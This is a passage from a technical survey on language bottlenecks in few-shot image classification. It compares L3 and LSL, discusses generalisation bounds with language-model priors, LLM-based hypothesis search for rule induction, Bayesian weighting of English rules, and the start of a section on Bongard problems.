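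These scores don't let us divide the remaining 22 points further. Those points include errors from images in which the network failed to recognise a shape, sentences the encoder misrepresented, and perhaps wrongly labelled query images. LSL makes visual mistakes too, so only a direct comparison of the two systems can show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses relative to LSL.

The same split would be harder to interpret on Birds, where no single sentence is the true description of a species. Replacing an inferred sentence with one of the 20 that workers wrote would swap one partial description for another.

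### What later systems add

Later work has mostly improved on LSL, not L3. Afham, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Rich Semantics Improve Few-Shot Learning*, replaced LSL's recurrent decoder with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their decoder, part of a system called RS-FSL, learns to produce each description both forwards and backwards, and they too discard it before testing. Using one photograph per species on Birds, they compared several extra training tasks for the same prototype classifier:

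| Extra task during training | Accuracy on Birds |
|---|---|
| None | 57.97 ± 0.96 |
| Predicting how far an image has been rotated | 59.20 ± 0.97 |
| Predicting a word embedding for the category | 60.25 ± 0.93 |
| Producing descriptions with a recurrent decoder, as in LSL | 61.24 ± 0.96 |
| Producing descriptions with RS-FSL's decoder | 63.86 ± 0.91 |

RS-FSL's decoder raised accuracy by 5.9 points, while predicting rotations, which involves no language, raised it by 1.2. This supports the view that most of the gain comes from the content of the descriptions. With a stronger starting classifier, RS-FSL reached 65.66 per cent. On ShapeWorld, with the small network, it scored 64.40 per cent against LSL's 63.25, but this gain is small and the intervals overlap.

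Only Liang and Zhang's four-photograph experiment on Birds gives independent evidence that L3 does worse than LSL. Afham and colleagues report scores for both systems that match the published ones to the last digit, and they mark L3's ShapeWorld score as taken from the earlier paper. Liang and Zhang's ShapeWorld scores for the two systems also match the published ones.

Liang and Zhang also propose DF-LSL, whose training is closer to L3's. Like LSL, it learns to produce descriptions, but it also encodes the true descriptions and learns to classify images with them, which is how L3 trains its interpreter. At test time it ignores text and compares the query image with each support image separately. It scored 75.37 per cent on Birds with four photographs, 8.4 points above L3. A system can therefore train an interpreter and still be accurate on Birds, and L3's lower score seems to come from relying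 on an inferred description at test time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DF-LSL also handles the support images differently.

Language can also be used only in training for ordinary classification, where a system learns every category from many photographs. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) trains a "teacher" network on images together with descriptions, and a "student" network that receives only the images and learns to imitate the teacher. On Birds, the student identified the species correctly 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 for the teacher and 90.3 for a standard network of the same type as the student. Some of the student's gain may come from the imitation itself, which can help even without text. These scores can't be compared with the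 few-shot ones, because the network trains on photographs of all the species it has to recognise.

### What LSL gives up

LSL is more accurate than L3 on Birds, but it classifies images without a description. When L3 mistakes one species for another, an engineer can replace the description it used and see whether the answer changes, which isn't possible with LSL.

A decoder kept after training can still produce descriptions. Afham and colleagues use one to describe new bird photographs, and recommend the text as a debugging tool that can show which attributes the model confused. The decoder works from the same image features as the classifier, so its text may well contain useful hints. If it produces "red belly" for a bird with an orange one, the features may not separate the two colours. But the classifier doesn't use the text, so changing "red" to "orange" wouldn't change any prediction.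 The decoder may also mention an attribute that had no influence on the similarity scores, or leave out the one that decided the answer.

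## When do words help a classifier generalise, and what can they not express?

L3 matched LSL on ShapeWorld but scored lower on Birds, perhaps partly because short descriptions can express only a limited number of rules. This limit protects a classifier from overfitting when one of those rules is right, but causes errors when none is. Andreas and colleagues argue for the benefit, saying that language comes with "a natural description length prior", meaning that rules people find useful take fewer words than odd ones. For example, "left of the circle" is short, while a rule about the average colour saturation of five particular pixels needs a long phrase that almost nobody would write.

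### Counting the possible descriptions

Suppose a classifier chooses from a fixed set *H* of |*H*| descriptions and picks one that labels all *n* examples correctly. The risk is that a bad description fits by luck. If a description is wrong on more than a fraction ε of images, it labels *n* independent examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, which is no more than *e*^(−ε*n*). The chance that any bad description in the set fits is therefore at most |*H*|*e*^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

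error ≤ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

ShapeWorld has 2,643 distinct captions, so with δ = 0.05 the numerator is 7.9 + 3.0, or about 10.9. With four examples the bound is about 2.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It takes 22 examples to guarantee better accuracy than guessing. With 100 examples the bound is about 0.11, so the chosen caption would be at least 89 per cent accurate, with 95 per cent confidence.

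The set of sentences must be fixed before the examples arrive. L3's proposer generates its ten sampled sentences from the support images, so we can't count only those ten. The 2,643 captions don't cover every sentence L3 can write, either. They average 12 words, and a 30-word vocabulary allows 30¹² strings of that length. Counting all of those strings, though most are gibberish, raises the bound at 100 examples from 0.11 to 0.44.

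The bound also assumes that the labelled examples are independent and drawn from the same mix of positive and negative images as the test. ShapeWorld support sets contain only positive images. Even 100 of these would bound only how often the chosen description rejects images that fit the concept, not how often it accepts images that don't.

Four examples still help. If they had mixed labels and each wrong caption agreed with the correct label half the time, they would eliminate fifteen-sixteenths of the wrong captions and leave about 165. To choose among these, the classifier needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to descriptions before the examples arrive. L3's proposer learns from the captions of 9,000 training problems which descriptions are likely.

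### Letting a language model supply the prior

Counting descriptions treats them all as equally likely. Assigning each description *w* a prior probability *P*(*w*) gives a sharper bound, with ln(1/*P*(*w*)) in place of ln|*H*|, so likely descriptions get tighter guarantees than unlikely ones. PAC-Bayes bounds, from learning theory, use priors in this way. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took the prior from the language model LLaMA-7B in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*.

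They applied it to CLIP, a pretrained model that encodes images and text as comparable lists of numbers. Each category has a short text, its prompt, and CLIP assigns an image to the category whose prompt has the most similar encoding. If *w* stands for the prompts of all the categories together, the bound is:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*(*w*)) + ln(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1)]

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If all tokens are equally likely, each one in a prompt adds 10.8 to the numerator. A token that the language model gives a probability of 1 in 100 adds only 4.6.

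Akinwande and colleagues tested prompts written by people and prompts built by a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the token that most improves training accuracy. The table gives error rates and bounds in per cent for the larger CLIP model they used. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

| Dataset and prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound from counting | Bound with language-model prior |
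|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

These bounds are unusually tight. Among the earlier ImageNet bounds the paper lists whose prior did not depend on the data, the best was 93.0 per cent. The paper also reports a test in which some CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with random ones. Ordinary neural networks can memorise random labels, but the prompts could not, and training accuracy fell along with test accuracy.

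The guarantee depends on CLIP not having trained on the same images, which outsiders can't check because its training data is not public. It also assumes, without explaining why, that some prompt makes CLIP classify well. The text doesn't have to be readable, because the mathematics limits the number of plausible texts regardless of what they mean, and would apply equally to a private code. When Akinwande and colleagues made the search favour tokens to which the language model gave high probability, the prompts did not become much more coherent.

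With fewer examples, the prior matters more. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that make a language model detect hate speech, using 150 to 300 labelled comments. When they gave the model that supplies the prior a sentence about the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable, the search produced "Is this hate speech?", with an error bound of 46.8 per cent and a test error of 11.2 per cent. Without any starting text, the best bound was 88.2 per cent. Even the better bound is weak, since a coin toss has an error of 50 per cent.

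In their results, one description may also have overfit. When the search optimised only training accuracy, it selected a 30-word question listing race, religion, intent and other criteria. This question had the lowest training error, 8.7 per cent, but its test error was 14.1 per cent, higher than the four-word question's. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

No prior can give a useful guarantee for a single problem with four examples. Even if a description had a prior probability of 1, the error bound for a rule that fits every example would be 3.0/4, or 0.75. L3's accuracy is an average over many problems, and it depends on the training problems resembling the test problems.

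A preference for likely text wouldn't necessarily fix L3's tendency to choose descriptions that are too general either. "A shape is to the left of a blue square" is shorter than the true description in the running example, and a language model might well assign it a higher probability.

### How much detail survives description

Choosing one of 2,643 captions conveys about 11 bits of information. A classifier that averages image features keeps 512 numbers, which take 512 bits even at one bit each. The 11 bits limit how many concepts a caption can select, but they don't limit how complicated each concept can be. The short phrase "a western grebe" can stand for a detailed visual category if the interpreter has already learned what the bird looks like. So how much is lost by using a caption depends on whether suitable words exist and whether the interpreter can apply them.

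*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much detail words can preserve. It contains 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, which a text-only model answers from captions. GPT-5 answered close to 98 per cent correctly from the images, and accuracy was about 9 points lower when the text-only model had only GPT-5's captions. The loss was about 5 points for shopping pages and 14 for scenes that a robot might encounter. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much smaller model, the average loss was 32 points.

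Longer captions scored much better, up to a point. With the strongest models, captions averaging 21 words scored about 54 per cent and captions of several hundred words scored about 90 per cent, but going from 317 to 471 words added almost nothing. ShapeWorld captions are shorter than any of these, but describing a concept is easier than writing such a caption, because the description needs to include only what the support images have in common, whereas the caption has to cover questions the captioner hasn't seen.

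*CaptionQA* probably understates how much information is lost when captions replace images, because its questions and answers are in words and so cannot cover a visual difference that nobody can describe. The losses can also be larger when a task depends on a particular small detail. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 stored records that contained enough information to answer a question and replaced their images with captions. Only 60.8 per cent of the records were still fully sufficient with captions from GPT-4o-mini, and 67.3 per cent with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B. One caption described a small loading spinner as a gear icon.

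*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. One model described photographs exhaustively, and another redrew them from the text. The new images were consistently more similar to their originals than to random photographs. That is a low standard, though, since a description as short as "a brown dog on a lawn" would probably meet it.

### Concepts that words handle badly

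Many visual categories depend on a threshold along a continuous scale. One Bongard problem separates elongated shapes from compact ones. People see the difference easily, but Langenfeld and colleagues note that the exact dividing line is very hard to guess, and their system fits it to the example images. The word "elongated" does not specify whether a shape twice as long as it is wide should count. A description could give a number, such as "at least three times as long as wide", but the proposer would have to estimate it and the interpreter would have to measure it.

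Vague words cause a further problem if the proposer and the interpreter use them differently. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 human ratings of statements containing words such as "few" and "many", covering 1,089 images. Vision-language models, like people, responded to the number of objects, but they were inconsistent between producing these words and judging whether they were appropriate. A bottleneck classifier does both, so its proposer might write "many circles" for a support set and its interpreter then reject similar images.

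Fine-grained differences are difficult when the relevant parts or shapes have no common name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to match a marked point in one picture to one of four points in another. Qwen3-VL-8B, when it reasoned in writing, correctly matched 65.3 per cent of points with familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, and 47.9 per cent of points without them, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame.

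The contrast was greater for drawn shapes. The same model matched circles, stars and other familiar shapes almost perfectly, but scored 57.1 per cent on random squiggles. When it reasoned in writing first, its score on squiggles fell to 37.7 per cent, although its internal features contained enough information to match 86.1 per cent of them. The Gemma models, however, gained two or three points from reasoning in writing. Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles improved their accuracy, but training them directly to match shapes improved it more.

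*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) disputes part of this explanation. Zhang used only the internal signals at the point where the model produces its answer, and found that the gap between those signals and the answers was nearly the same for squiggles and familiar shapes. Missing names therefore do not explain why the model fails to use information it has. But names also raised accuracy in Zhang's experiments, which is the most important result for a language bottleneck. Neither paper tests a bottleneck directly, because the models could see both pictures.

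In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models matched the silhouettes of familiar objects more accurately than abstract shapes. People were nearly perfect on all the tests, so they don't seem to need names for shapes in order to match them.

Birds involves many such fine differences, which may be one reason L3 did worse there than a classifier without language. Mu and colleagues show that some of L3's bird descriptions were wrong, for instance about plumage colour. Their shuffling experiment also suggests that descriptions matter less on Birds than on ShapeWorld. When they paired descriptions with the wrong problems, LSL still did no worse on Birds than the classifier without language.

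Familiar names can hide this difficulty. *PEEB* (2024) reports that the accuracy of one CLIP-based bird classifier fell from 53.8 to 7.7 per cent when scientific names replaced common ones, such as "Passerina ciris" for "Painted Bunting". But PEEB, which matches written descriptions of body parts to a photograph, reached 64.3 per cent on the 200 species without using names. Words can therefore distinguish many species when the descriptions are detailed enough. However, PEEB is given those descriptions, whereas L3 has to infer them from one or a few photographs.

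Overall appearance is hard to describe for a different reason: it depends on texture, colour and composition across the whole image. *Describe-to-Score* (2025) compares ways of predicting how complex an image looks. Models that used the image reached a correlation of up to 0.949 with the reference scores, and models that used only captions did much worse. Combining images and text gave a small improvement over images alone. Shahgir and colleagues found that models were better at matching paintings by style when they recognised the artist. An artist's name can replace a long description of brushwork, except when the style is new and has no such name.

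### When the limit is worth having

Limiting a classifier's capacity guards against overfitting only if the classifier can still express the right concept, or something close to it. ShapeWorld is constructed to meet this condition. On real photographs, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIP prompts with a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted directly to CLIP's image features), using 20 training images per category.

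| Dataset and classifier | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, prompts | 2.0 | 13.8 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 0.0 | 3.8 | 259.1 |
| CIFAR-100, prompts | 15.6 | 36.7 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 0.0 | 19.8 | 371.5 |

The prompts had much better generalisation guarantees than the linear probe, but much worse test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the search couldn't find prompts that fitted even the training images well. On CIFAR-10 it did, but their error rose by 11.8 points between training and test, compared with 3.8 points for the linear probe, whose guarantee was useless. This can happen because a bound only limits how severe overfitting can be, so a high bound doesn't mean the classifier will overfit.

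The linear probe probably did well because CLIP's features already place photographs of the same category close together. This is also a kind of prior, but it isn't expressed in words, so it can separate two categories even when no word names the difference. A language bottleneck is more likely to help when the features are poorly suited to the task and the concept combines parts that have names, as on ShapeWorld.

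The contrast between ShapeWorld and Birds fits this account but can't establish it, because the two datasets also differ in their images, their descriptions and the number of support images. A cleaner test would keep the ShapeWorld problems and replace some of the named shapes with squiggles. If the account is right, L3 should lose more accuracy than LSL.

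## How do large language models search for a rule that fits a few examples?

L3 sampled its candidate sentences from a small network trained on captions from the same dataset. A large language model can suggest rules for an unfamiliar kind of problem without that training, and it can also write programs that carry them out. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) combined the two abilities. Each of its problems gives a few inputs with their outputs, rather than images with yes-or-no labels. The system has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

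### From examples to a program

A problem that appears in a later paper's prompt makes a convenient illustration. The list [7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44] becomes [91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2], and [76] stays [76]. The rule is to remove duplicates and sort from largest to smallest. In its fullest form, the search of Wang and colleagues goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the examples and writes 64 candidate rules in English, with enough randomness that they differ.
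2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 rules into eight. In another version, a person picks out a correct rule if there is one.
3. For each remaining rule, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs.
4. The computer runs every program on the examples. If a program crashes or gives a wrong output, GPT-4 receives the error and writes a new version, for up to three rounds.
5. A program that reproduces all the examples produces the answer for the new input. If there is none, the program that reproduces the most examples does so.

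Suppose GPT-4 proposes the rule "sort the list from largest to smallest". A program for this rule gets [76] right but turns the first list into [91, 44, 19, 19, 7, 7, 5, 2]. GPT-4 then receives the expected and actual outputs, and may add a line that removes duplicates. That would make the program correct, but the English rule would still be wrong.

### What each stage adds

Wang and colleagues tried the method on four datasets. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids, which GPT-4 received as arrays of numbers. 1D-ARC has similar puzzles on a single row, List Functions has problems like the one above, and SyGuS has text edits like those people make in spreadsheets. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

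| Dataset | GPT-4 answers directly | Programs without English rules | English rules, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (100 problems) | 17 | 23 | 30 |
| 1D-ARC (108) | 39.6 | 61.1 | 73.1 |
| List Functions (100) | 31 | 59 | 69 |
| SyGuS (89) | – | 94.3 | 94.3 |

Later models have far exceeded these scores on the first version of the ARC benchmark, but the differences between the columns still help explain what the parts of the method do.

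Turning rules into programs makes the largest difference. GPT-4 solved 19 per cent of the ARC problems when it wrote a rule in English and applied it directly, and it did no better with rules written by people. When it turned those human-written rules into programs, it solved 45 per cent. GPT-4 could therefore often write working code for a rule that it could not follow itself. L3 had a similar weakness in string editing, where its accuracy rose by 14 points when ordinary software applied the inferred expressions.

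The benefit of writing the rule in English first is less certain on ARC than it appears from the table. The version without English rules generated 64 programs and kept the best, while the full version also had three rounds of revision. Before revision, the full version scored 24 per cent, only one point more than the version without rules. The gains of 12 points on 1D-ARC and 10 on List Functions are better evidence for the English step, because both versions tested a similar number of programs there. On SyGuS, GPT-4 wrote correct programs so easily that English rules added nothing.

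The search on ARC failed at the first step for 51 of the 100 problems, where people who checked the 64 rules found no correct one. When they gave GPT-4 the correct rules for the other 49, it wrote working programs for 33.

The wording of a rule also mattered, because the component that carries out the rule can misinterpret wording that is clear to a person. For one puzzle, a person's rule described a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4's program wrongly treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4's own rule mentioned a "3x3 colored square", which led to a correct program.

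### Where the search goes wrong

In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure with GPT-4o on 100 list problems that Joshua Rule and others had already given to people. The learner sees the examples one at a time and predicts each output before seeing it, with zero to ten earlier examples to draw on. People predicted 52.1 per cent of the outputs correctly, and hypothesis search predicted 48.7 per cent. GPT-4o scored 35.9 per cent when it wrote a program directly, and Codex, an older model trained on code, scored 32.2 per cent.

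However, hypothesis search could call the model up to 257 times for one prediction: 64 times to propose rules, once to summarise them and up to 192 times to write and revise programs. GPT-4o in the direct condition wrote only one program, so some of the 13-point gap may come from the extra attempts rather than the English rules.

To find out where the errors came from, Parab and colleagues had another language model compare the proposed rules with the official ones. The results below cover 5,500 predictions. A prediction counts as correct if any of the programs tied for the best fit got it right, so the scores are higher than the 48.7 per cent above.

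| Outcome of the English steps | Share of predictions | New output correct |
|---|---|---|
| A correct rule survived summarising | 34% | 95.9% |
| A correct rule was lost in summarising | 12% | 75.3% |
| No correct rule was proposed | 54% | 37.0% |

Summarising the candidate rules saves money but discards about a quarter of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues did it because testing one rule could cost up to $1.50 at 2023 prices, or $96 for all 64 rules for a problem. Their summaries were also often vaguer than the original rules.

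The number of samples needed depends on how likely the model is to produce the right rule. If each sample has an independent 5 per cent chance of being correct, ten samples have a 40 per cent chance of including a correct rule, and 64 samples have a 96 per cent chance. If each sample has only a 0.5 per cent chance, 64 samples have a 27 per cent chance. Real samples are not independent, since a model that misreads a grid once will probably misread it again, so further samples may help less than these figures suggest.

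Revising the programs rarely makes up for not having the right rule either. In experiments by Parab and colleagues, predictions took an average of 136 revisions when no program fitted the examples and about 50 when one did. Revision mostly fixed programming mistakes. When the rule itself was wrong, revision led to a program that fitted every example in only 4.3 per cent of cases.

A program that fits every example can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that an ARC program that reproduced all the examples almost always solved the test input as well. But in the counts that Parab and colleagues publish for lists, programs that fitted every example got the new output right about 96 per cent of the time if a correct rule had been proposed, and only about 29 per cent if none had. Many of the cases without a correct rule probably had few examples or none, so almost any program would fit.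 A whole grid, as in ARC, also rules out more wrong programs than a short list does.

According to the judging model, 45.4 per cent of the programs that passed the single test did not implement the true rule. That model may have made mistakes, but one test is clearly a weak check. For example, a program that returns every list unchanged would pass if the test input were [76].

### The sentence is not always the bottleneck

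Both research groups show GPT-4 or GPT-4o the examples again when asking it to write a program. Parab and colleagues' prompt presents the English rule as guidance the model "may want to use". The examples can therefore bypass the rule and shape the program directly. This helps explain how the search made correct predictions in 37 per cent of the cases without a correct rule, although luck must account for some of those predictions.

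The program is still a bottleneck, because the examples can affect the answer only through its code. Python runs the code exactly as written, so the program cannot have a hidden meaning for the interpreter. But to know what the system will do, a person has to read the program rather than the sentence. The program may also consist of special cases that fit the examples without describing any concept.

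*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured how badly rules that fit a few examples can generalise. Each problem shows several small "worlds" of objects, described by two properties and two relations between objects, and marks which objects belong to a hidden concept. The model must write one logical formula that picks out those objects in every world, and a computer can check the formula exactly. In the main set of 375 problems, Grok 4 found a fitting formula for 50.7 per cent, GPT-5.4 for 43.5 per cent and GPT-4o for none. A specialised search program with no language model found one for 65.9 per cent.

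Many of the fitting formulas were much longer than the rule that had generated the problem. Batzoglou tested the formulas on new worlds. When GPT-5.4's formula was about as long as the original rule or shorter, it picked out the right objects in 92.6 per cent of the new worlds. When it was longer, that fell to 24.8 per cent. For problems where different models had found both a compact formula and a bloated one, the compact ones were right in 86.9 per cent of new worlds and the bloated ones in 12.5 per cent, so the tendency of hard problems to produce long formulas does not fully explain the gap.

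Short formulas had some advantage because Batzoglou generated the problems from a library of fairly short rules. But the bloated formulas also fit every example, so a search that ranks formulas only by fit would not favor the shorter ones.

A model that works without a written rule may not need to find a rule. *Hero's Journey* (2026) tests language models and people on text games with hidden rules. The correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.54 across models and games, compared with 0.85 for people. The paper suggests that models may sometimes succeed by retrieving examples they have already seen.

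### Weighing rules instead of only testing them

Bayesian inference gives a search a way to choose among rules that all fit. It multiplies two numbers for each rule *w*:

*P*(*w* | *S*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × ∏ *P*(*x* | *w*), with one factor for each example *x* in the support set *S*

Here *P*(*w*) is again the prior, and the likelihood, *P*(*x* | *w*), is how probable the example would be if the rule were true. Multiplying each rule's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all the rules, gives the rule's posterior probability, which is how probable the rule is given the examples. L3 makes its final choice without a prior.

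The likelihood can favour narrow rules over broad ones. When someone picks images at random from those that fit a concept, each of those images is more likely to be picked if the concept is narrow. If a concept covers |*w*| images, an image that fits it has a likelihood of 1/|*w*|, and any other image has a likelihood of zero. This preference for narrow rules is called the size principle. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) made it part of a general theory of how people extend a concept from examples.

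Suppose "circle" describes 30 per cent of all images and "red circle" describes 5 per cent. An image of a red circle is then six times as likely to turn up as an example of "red circle" as of "circle". One such image favours the narrower rule by 6 to 1, two favour it by 36 to 1, and four by 1,296 to 1. The broad rule also fits all four images, but if it were true, it would be unlikely that every circle was red.

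A preference for short rules hardly changes this. One prior used in recent work divides a rule's probability by about 2.7 for each extra word. "Red circle" is one word longer than "circle", so after four examples it is still about 477 times as probable as "circle".

The size principle would correct L3's tendency to choose descriptions that are too general. In the running example, the invented scores were 0.45 for the true description, "a red circle is to the left of a blue square", and 0.73 for "a shape is to the left of a blue square". If the first description fits 2 per cent of images and the second fits 20 per cent, dividing each score by the fourth power of its description's share makes the true description's score about 6,000 times the other's. L3 could estimate these shares by averaging the interpreter's probabilities over many unlabelled images.

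This calculation is valid only if the examples are random members of the concept. ShapeWorld meets this condition because it generates its support images from the true caption. If a teacher instead picks images at random from all images and then labels them, "circle" and "red circle" predict the same label for every red circle, so those examples don't favour either rule. Negative examples then have to rule out "circle".

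The principle can also favor a rule that is too narrow. If all four support images happen to contain a green cross, a rule that mentions the cross covers fewer images and so gets a higher likelihood, and only the prior counts against it. Another positive example without a cross would exclude this rule, but excluding a rule that is too broad takes a negative example. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which has language models discover hidden categories by testing guesses, distinguishes these two errors. If the category is "animal", "mammal" is too narrow and "living thing" is too broad. A model that guesses "living thing" would have to ask about a living thing that isn't an animal, such as a plant, to discover its mistake.

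### Fitting the prior to people

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) applied this calculation to English rules proposed by a language model. Its first test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers between 1 and 100 are to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly certain that other powers of two belong, think that 24 is possible, and consider 23 very unlikely.

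For each set of numbers, Codex proposed up to 100 rules in English and then translated each into Python. It translated from the sentence alone, so in this version the examples could affect the program only through the English rule. The program listed the numbers that fit the rule, and the length of that list determined the likelihood of the examples. Ellis also allowed a small chance that an example was a random number, so that one example that didn't fit wouldn't eliminate a rule.

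He compared two priors. One was the probability that a small pretrained language model gave to the sentence. For the other, a sentence encoder turned each rule into 384 numbers, and the prior was a weighted combination of them:

*P*(*w*) ∝ exp(θ · φ(*w*))

Here φ(*w*) is the encoded rule and θ is the list of weights. If a proportion *r* of people think a test number belongs to the concept, and the model gives this a probability of *p*, training adjusts θ to maximize *r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*). People didn't have to state the rule they had in mind, because training used only their judgments about particular numbers. Ellis measured the fit on judgments he had left out of training.

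The fitted prior predicted people's ratings in the Number Game very closely, while GPT-4's own answers differed markedly from those ratings. But this test could not show which was more accurate, because there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

A second experiment used data on 112 logical concepts from 1,596 participants, who saw up to five shapes at a time, guessed which ones belonged to a concept and then learned the correct answers. With 100 proposals for each group of shapes, Ellis's model explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3 per cent of theirs. The fitted prior was essential, perhaps because people can phrase a complicated concept in many ways and the pretrained prior was sensitive to phrasing. Because the examples included negative ones, the model did not need the size principle.

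The model could also suggest how people had misunderstood a concept. When the concept was "the largest, if it is also blue", both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue one". The model could also express concepts that the designers of a rival system had not foreseen. Ellis tested one of these, "shapes with the majority colour", on new participants, who learned it quickly, as the model predicted. The rival system had 28 basic logical operations and could not represent the concept.

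The evidence that people follow the size principle is mixed. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when told that the examples came from the concept, but not consistently. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared Bayesian models with people's answers to 255 sets of numbers. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1, the standard model differed from people by 0.36, and a version without the size principle differed slightly less, by 0.33. But Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) found strong support for a Bayesian account in experiments on how adults and children learn the names of objects. A classifier can use the size principle for its accuracy whether or not people follow it.

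### How many rules are enough?

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extends Ellis's approach to examples that arrive one at a time. Its model keeps a small pool of rules, each with an English description and a Python program, so it doesn't have to start a new search for each example. After every example, GPT-4 proposes revisions, and the model reweights the rules, drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones.

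On 250 list problems, the model matched people's average accuracy better with five proposals than an earlier system did with 500,000 programs. This measures similarity to people, who often fail, so it doesn't show that five proposals are enough to find the right rule. In a game where players work out a hidden rule by building their own examples, the model became less like people when it had too much computing time.

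A small pool also makes the answer depend on the order of the examples. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", even when the next numbers are 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The model did the same, and the effect was stronger with a smaller pool. This would be a flaw in a classifier, because a support set has no meaningful order.

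Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose not to use reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. They argue that this training rewards finding one best answer, whereas Bayesian inference needs many plausible ones. They did not test this, and it may not matter for a classifier that needs only one good rule. But if the model never proposes the right rule, no method of weighting the candidates can recover it.

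### One rule or an average of rules

Once a search has weighted its rules, it can predict in two ways. It can apply the most probable rule, or it can let every rule vote in proportion to its probability:

*P*(yes | *x*, *S*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *S*) × *f*(*x*, *w*), summed over the candidate rules *w*

Suppose the search for the running example ends with the three rules below, whose probabilities are invented. The query image shows a green circle to the left of a blue square.

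| Rule | Probability | Label for the query image |
|---|---|---|
| a red circle is to the left of a blue square | 0.40 | no |
| a circle is to the left of a blue square | 0.35 | yes |
| a circle is to the left of a square | 0.25 | yes |

The most probable rule gives "no", but the average over all the rules gives "yes" a probability of 0.60. If the probabilities are accurate, "yes" is the better answer, because the most probable rule is still more likely to be wrong than right. Averaging helps most when several rules remain plausible. If one rule had a probability of 0.99, the two methods would almost always agree.

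People's judgments look more like an average over rules. In the comparison by Bazigaran and Sohn, the difference from people rose from 0.36 to 0.60 when the Bayesian model used only its most probable rule. By contrast, the reasoning model o1-mini was closest to a model that ignores the prior and picks the single rule with the highest likelihood, and it hardly generalised after one example. The test measured similarity to people, not accuracy, so neither result shows which method classifies better. In addition, o1-mini is no longer a current model.

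When a classifier averages over rules, a reader can't reliably predict its answer from a single rule. A person who reads "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" will expect "no" for the green circle, but the classifier will answer "yes". The classifier could print all its rules with their probabilities, but Ellis's model used 50 to 100 rules, and a reader would have to apply each one to the image and add up the results.

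The probabilities also carry information that isn't in any of the sentences. If another support set led to the same three rules with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the answer for the green circle would change to "no". Under the definition of a language bottleneck, the probabilities are a bypass unless they count as part of the description. With a hundred rules, they are a list of a hundred numbers fitted to the examples, much like the lists that ordinary few-shot classifiers use.

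*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) writes the Bayesian model of the Number Game as a small neural network. Each unit in the hidden layer stands for one rule, and its activation is that rule's posterior probability. Every unit has a readable name, but the prediction comes from a weighted sum of all the units.

A classifier can keep a single readable description if it uses the probabilities only to choose a rule and then applies that rule alone. It could also print the rule's probability as a warning. If the probability were 0.40, as in the example, the reader would know that the description determines the label but that the concept it describes is more likely wrong than right.

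## Can rule search solve few-shot problems made of images?

The searches in the previous section mostly worked on lists, grids and text edits that the language model could read exactly. With images, a system also has to work out what each picture shows. Bongard problems are a useful test of this because the answer to each is a sentence stating what separates the six diagrams on the left from the six on the right. A system can fail by misreading the diagrams, never proposing the right rule, or applying the right rule incorrectly.

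### Searching a hand-built visual language

*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2018) avoided most misreadings by using clean, high-resolution diagrams. Ordinary image-processing software found each shape and measured properties such as size, position and number of corners. The paper defines a formal language for rules about these shapes, in which "LEFT: ∃(TRIANGLES)" means that every image on the left contains a triangle and no image on the right does.

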